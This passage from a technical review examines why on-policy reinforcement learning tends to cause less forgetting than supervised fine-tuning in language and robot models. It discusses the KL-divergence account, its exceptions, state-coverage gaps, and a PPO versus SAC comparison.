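Shortly before the robot studies, two groups had found the same difference between supervised and reinforcement learning in language models. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributes the difference to how far training moves the policy from its starting point. It measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which CLEAR also uses for policy cloning. The divergence is KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the starting policy and π the new one, and it becomes large when the new policy gives very low probability to an action that the starting policy often took.

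Suppose a robot can bring a block to its goal by pushing or lifting, and both always work. The starting policy pushes with probability 0.9 and lifts with probability 0.1. With on-policy reinforcement learning, every attempt succeeds, all advantages are zero, and the policy stays where it is. With supervised training, the outcome depends on the demonstrator:

| Training | Push | Lift | KL from the starting policy |
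|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Demonstrations that always push | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Demonstrations that always lift | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.82 |

All three policies solve the task equally well, but the last departs from the robot's usual behaviour without any benefit. If the network uses the same weights for other tasks, this change may worsen its performance on them.

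If only lifting works, reinforcement learning must also make lifting the usual action. If the probability of lifting reaches 0.99, the divergence is again 3.82. In this account, on-policy learning has an advantage only when some good solutions are closer to the starting policy than others.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this preference. If a policy discards its failed attempts and keeps the successful ones in their original proportions, the result is closer to the original than any other policy that always succeeds. For example, if three actions have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last fails, the new probabilities are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. A policy-gradient step moves the original policy towards this new one, and under certain conditions repeated steps lead to the successful policy nearest the starting point.

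The proof assumes a single decision with a reward of 0 or 1, a class of policies that does not generally include neural networks, and nearly exact fitting at every step. It also uses KL(π‖π₀), the divergence in the other direction. The theorem therefore makes the preference plausible but doesn't guarantee it for a robot that acts over hundreds of steps.

### Tests of the KL account

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They ran reinforcement learning and supervised training with many settings each, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on older ones. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with little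 loss elsewhere, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new task but lost older abilities.

An experiment to find the cause used a small network that had learned to classify digits as even or odd and to recognize clothing. The network was then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so there were many equally good solutions. Across roughly 500 runs per method, the KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

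The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing answers and used them for supervised training. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training is therefore not harmful in itself, but it can teach answers that are further from the model's own than they need to be.

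A further comparison on the science questions separated two features of reinforcement learning: training on the model's own answers and learning from failures. A method that used only the model's own correct answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad answers written by other models forgot about as much as ordinary supervised training.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen language models of up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-weight Llama model, in percentage points. REINFORCE is a simpler on-policy method than GRPO.

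| Training task | Method | Gain on the task | Drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| Instructions | REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Instructions | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Arithmetic | Supervised | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Arithmetic | REINFORCE | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Arithmetic | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |

GRPO learned more than supervised training on arithmetic and forgot nothing. Supervised training learned more on instructions, so its larger drop there may be partly a result of learning more. Removing GRPO's explicit KL penalty made little difference except when the Llama models were trained on instructions.

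Chen and colleagues also tested how recent the model's own data must be to limit forgetting. Supervised training on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. When the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. Refreshing the data this way takes much less computation than generating it at every step.

The first of these results is hard to reconcile with the KL account. Correct answers sampled from the starting model follow the nearest successful distribution in Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, so training on them should have preserved old skills. One possible explanation is that repeated training on only a few answers per question pushes the model well past that distribution.

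Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across all models, tasks and methods. When they trained a small Qwen model on general knowledge, using its own earlier answers produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, whereas using a larger model's answers produced a divergence of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points. KL divergence separates reinforcement learning from supervised training quite well, but it doesn't reliably rank kinds of supervised training by how much forgetting they cause.

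They found two further exceptions in a simple simulation that represented the policy's behaviour with bell curves. When the policy was a single curve that had to move, the simulated version of reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old behaviour than supervised training did (0.70 against 0.64). When the policy had one curve for old behaviour and another that could move to the new task, reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact, but it began to forget as the new target moved further away. A pretrained model presumably resembles the second case, since it has many kinds of behaviour to draw on.

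*Simple Recipe Works* adds a stronger exception, because both its small network and its fully trained large model collapsed under on-policy reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know why a larger divergence on the new task damages old abilities, and that they did not test online off-policy algorithms.

### Skills for states the agent has not yet reached

The KL account may also miss skills that an agent loses in states absent from the new task's data, because it measures the change in the policy only on that data. This gap matters more for agents acting over time than for a language model answering one question.

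Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied this loss within a single task. Suppose a pretrained robot can pick up objects but can't open drawers, and must take an object out of a drawer. At first it practises only with the closed drawer. By the time it learns to open the drawer, training may have erased its ability to pick up objects. The researchers call this a state coverage gap.

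They built a longer version from four Meta-World stages that the robot had to complete in one episode: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling a peg out of a wall and pushing an object around a wall. A SAC agent pretrained on the last two stages had to learn the first two. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate on the final stage had dropped to zero, although it still gave high probability to some of the right actions. As in the theory section's example of 50 choices in a row, partial forgetting was enough to make the agent fail the whole task. The pretrained agent learned no faster than one that started from scratch.

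Behavioural cloning of the old skills prevented most of this loss, and the agent completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. Keeping old experience in the replay buffer also helped, as did EWC to a lesser degree.

On-policy learning did not prevent forgetting. In Montezuma's Revenge, a PPO agent first learned to play from the seventh room onwards and then had to start from the first. It took about 20 million steps to reach the seventh room again, and by then its success rate there had dropped considerably. With behavioral cloning or elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the success rate stayed close to its original level.

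A second form of the problem appeared in the dungeon game NetHack. The pretrained agent had learned to imitate a much better computer player, but because of small mistakes it rarely got past the first level. Fine-tuning with an on-policy algorithm then improved its play near the start, but the agent lost skills it needed deeper in the dungeon. The researchers call this an imperfect cloning gap. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score. Kickstarting, which penalizes departures from the pretrained policy in the states the agent currently visits, raised it from about 5,000 points to over 10,000.

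The kickstarting penalty is the same divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues use to predict forgetting, KL(π₀‖π) on the new task's states. It worked well for the overall NetHack score but poorly for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, because the agent did not reach any puzzles early in training. A small divergence in the states an agent visits therefore does not guarantee a small divergence in other states. Cloning from the expert's recorded states preserved the Sokoban skill better. In the robot sequence and Montezuma's Revenge, kickstarting failed completely because it also held the agent to its useless old behaviour in the early stages.

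Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion weights or methods such as LoRA. Forgetting may be milder in a large pretrained model, and the good results on held-out LIBERO tasks are some evidence for this. But those tasks closely resemble the training tasks, so they are a weaker test than a skill the robot needs only at the end of a long job.

### Why PPO forgot sooner than SAC

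In the parking study, on-policy PPO forgot each task as soon as training moved on, while off-policy SAC kept the first one much longer. This seems to contradict the finding that on-policy learning protects old skills, but the comparisons differ in three ways:

| | Parking study | Language and robot models |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy learning compared with | Off-policy reinforcement learning | Supervised training on other policies' answers or actions |
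| Starting point | Random weights | A large pretrained model |
| Access to old tasks' data | SAC only, through its buffer | Neither method in the main comparisons |

Access to old data probably explains most of SAC's advantage, since SAC forgot the first task as that task's data left its buffer. In Continual World, where SAC normally emptied its buffer at every change of task, it forgot almost everything when fine-tuned sequentially. Off-policy learning does not protect old skills unless the buffer still contains data from the old tasks.

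The starting point explains why being on-policy helped so little with PPO. A pretrained robot model that succeeds in half of its attempts can improve by choosing its better actions more often, but the parking agent knew only the manoeuvres it had just learned and had to change them substantially for the next angle. In terms of the KL account, there may have been no good solution close to its current policy. The small network in *Simple Recipe Works* also lost its skills despite learning on-policy.

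The missing experiment would compare on-policy and off-policy reinforcement learning in the same large pretrained model, with and without old data in the buffer. It would show whether on-policy learning has an advantage over off-policy learning or only over imitation.
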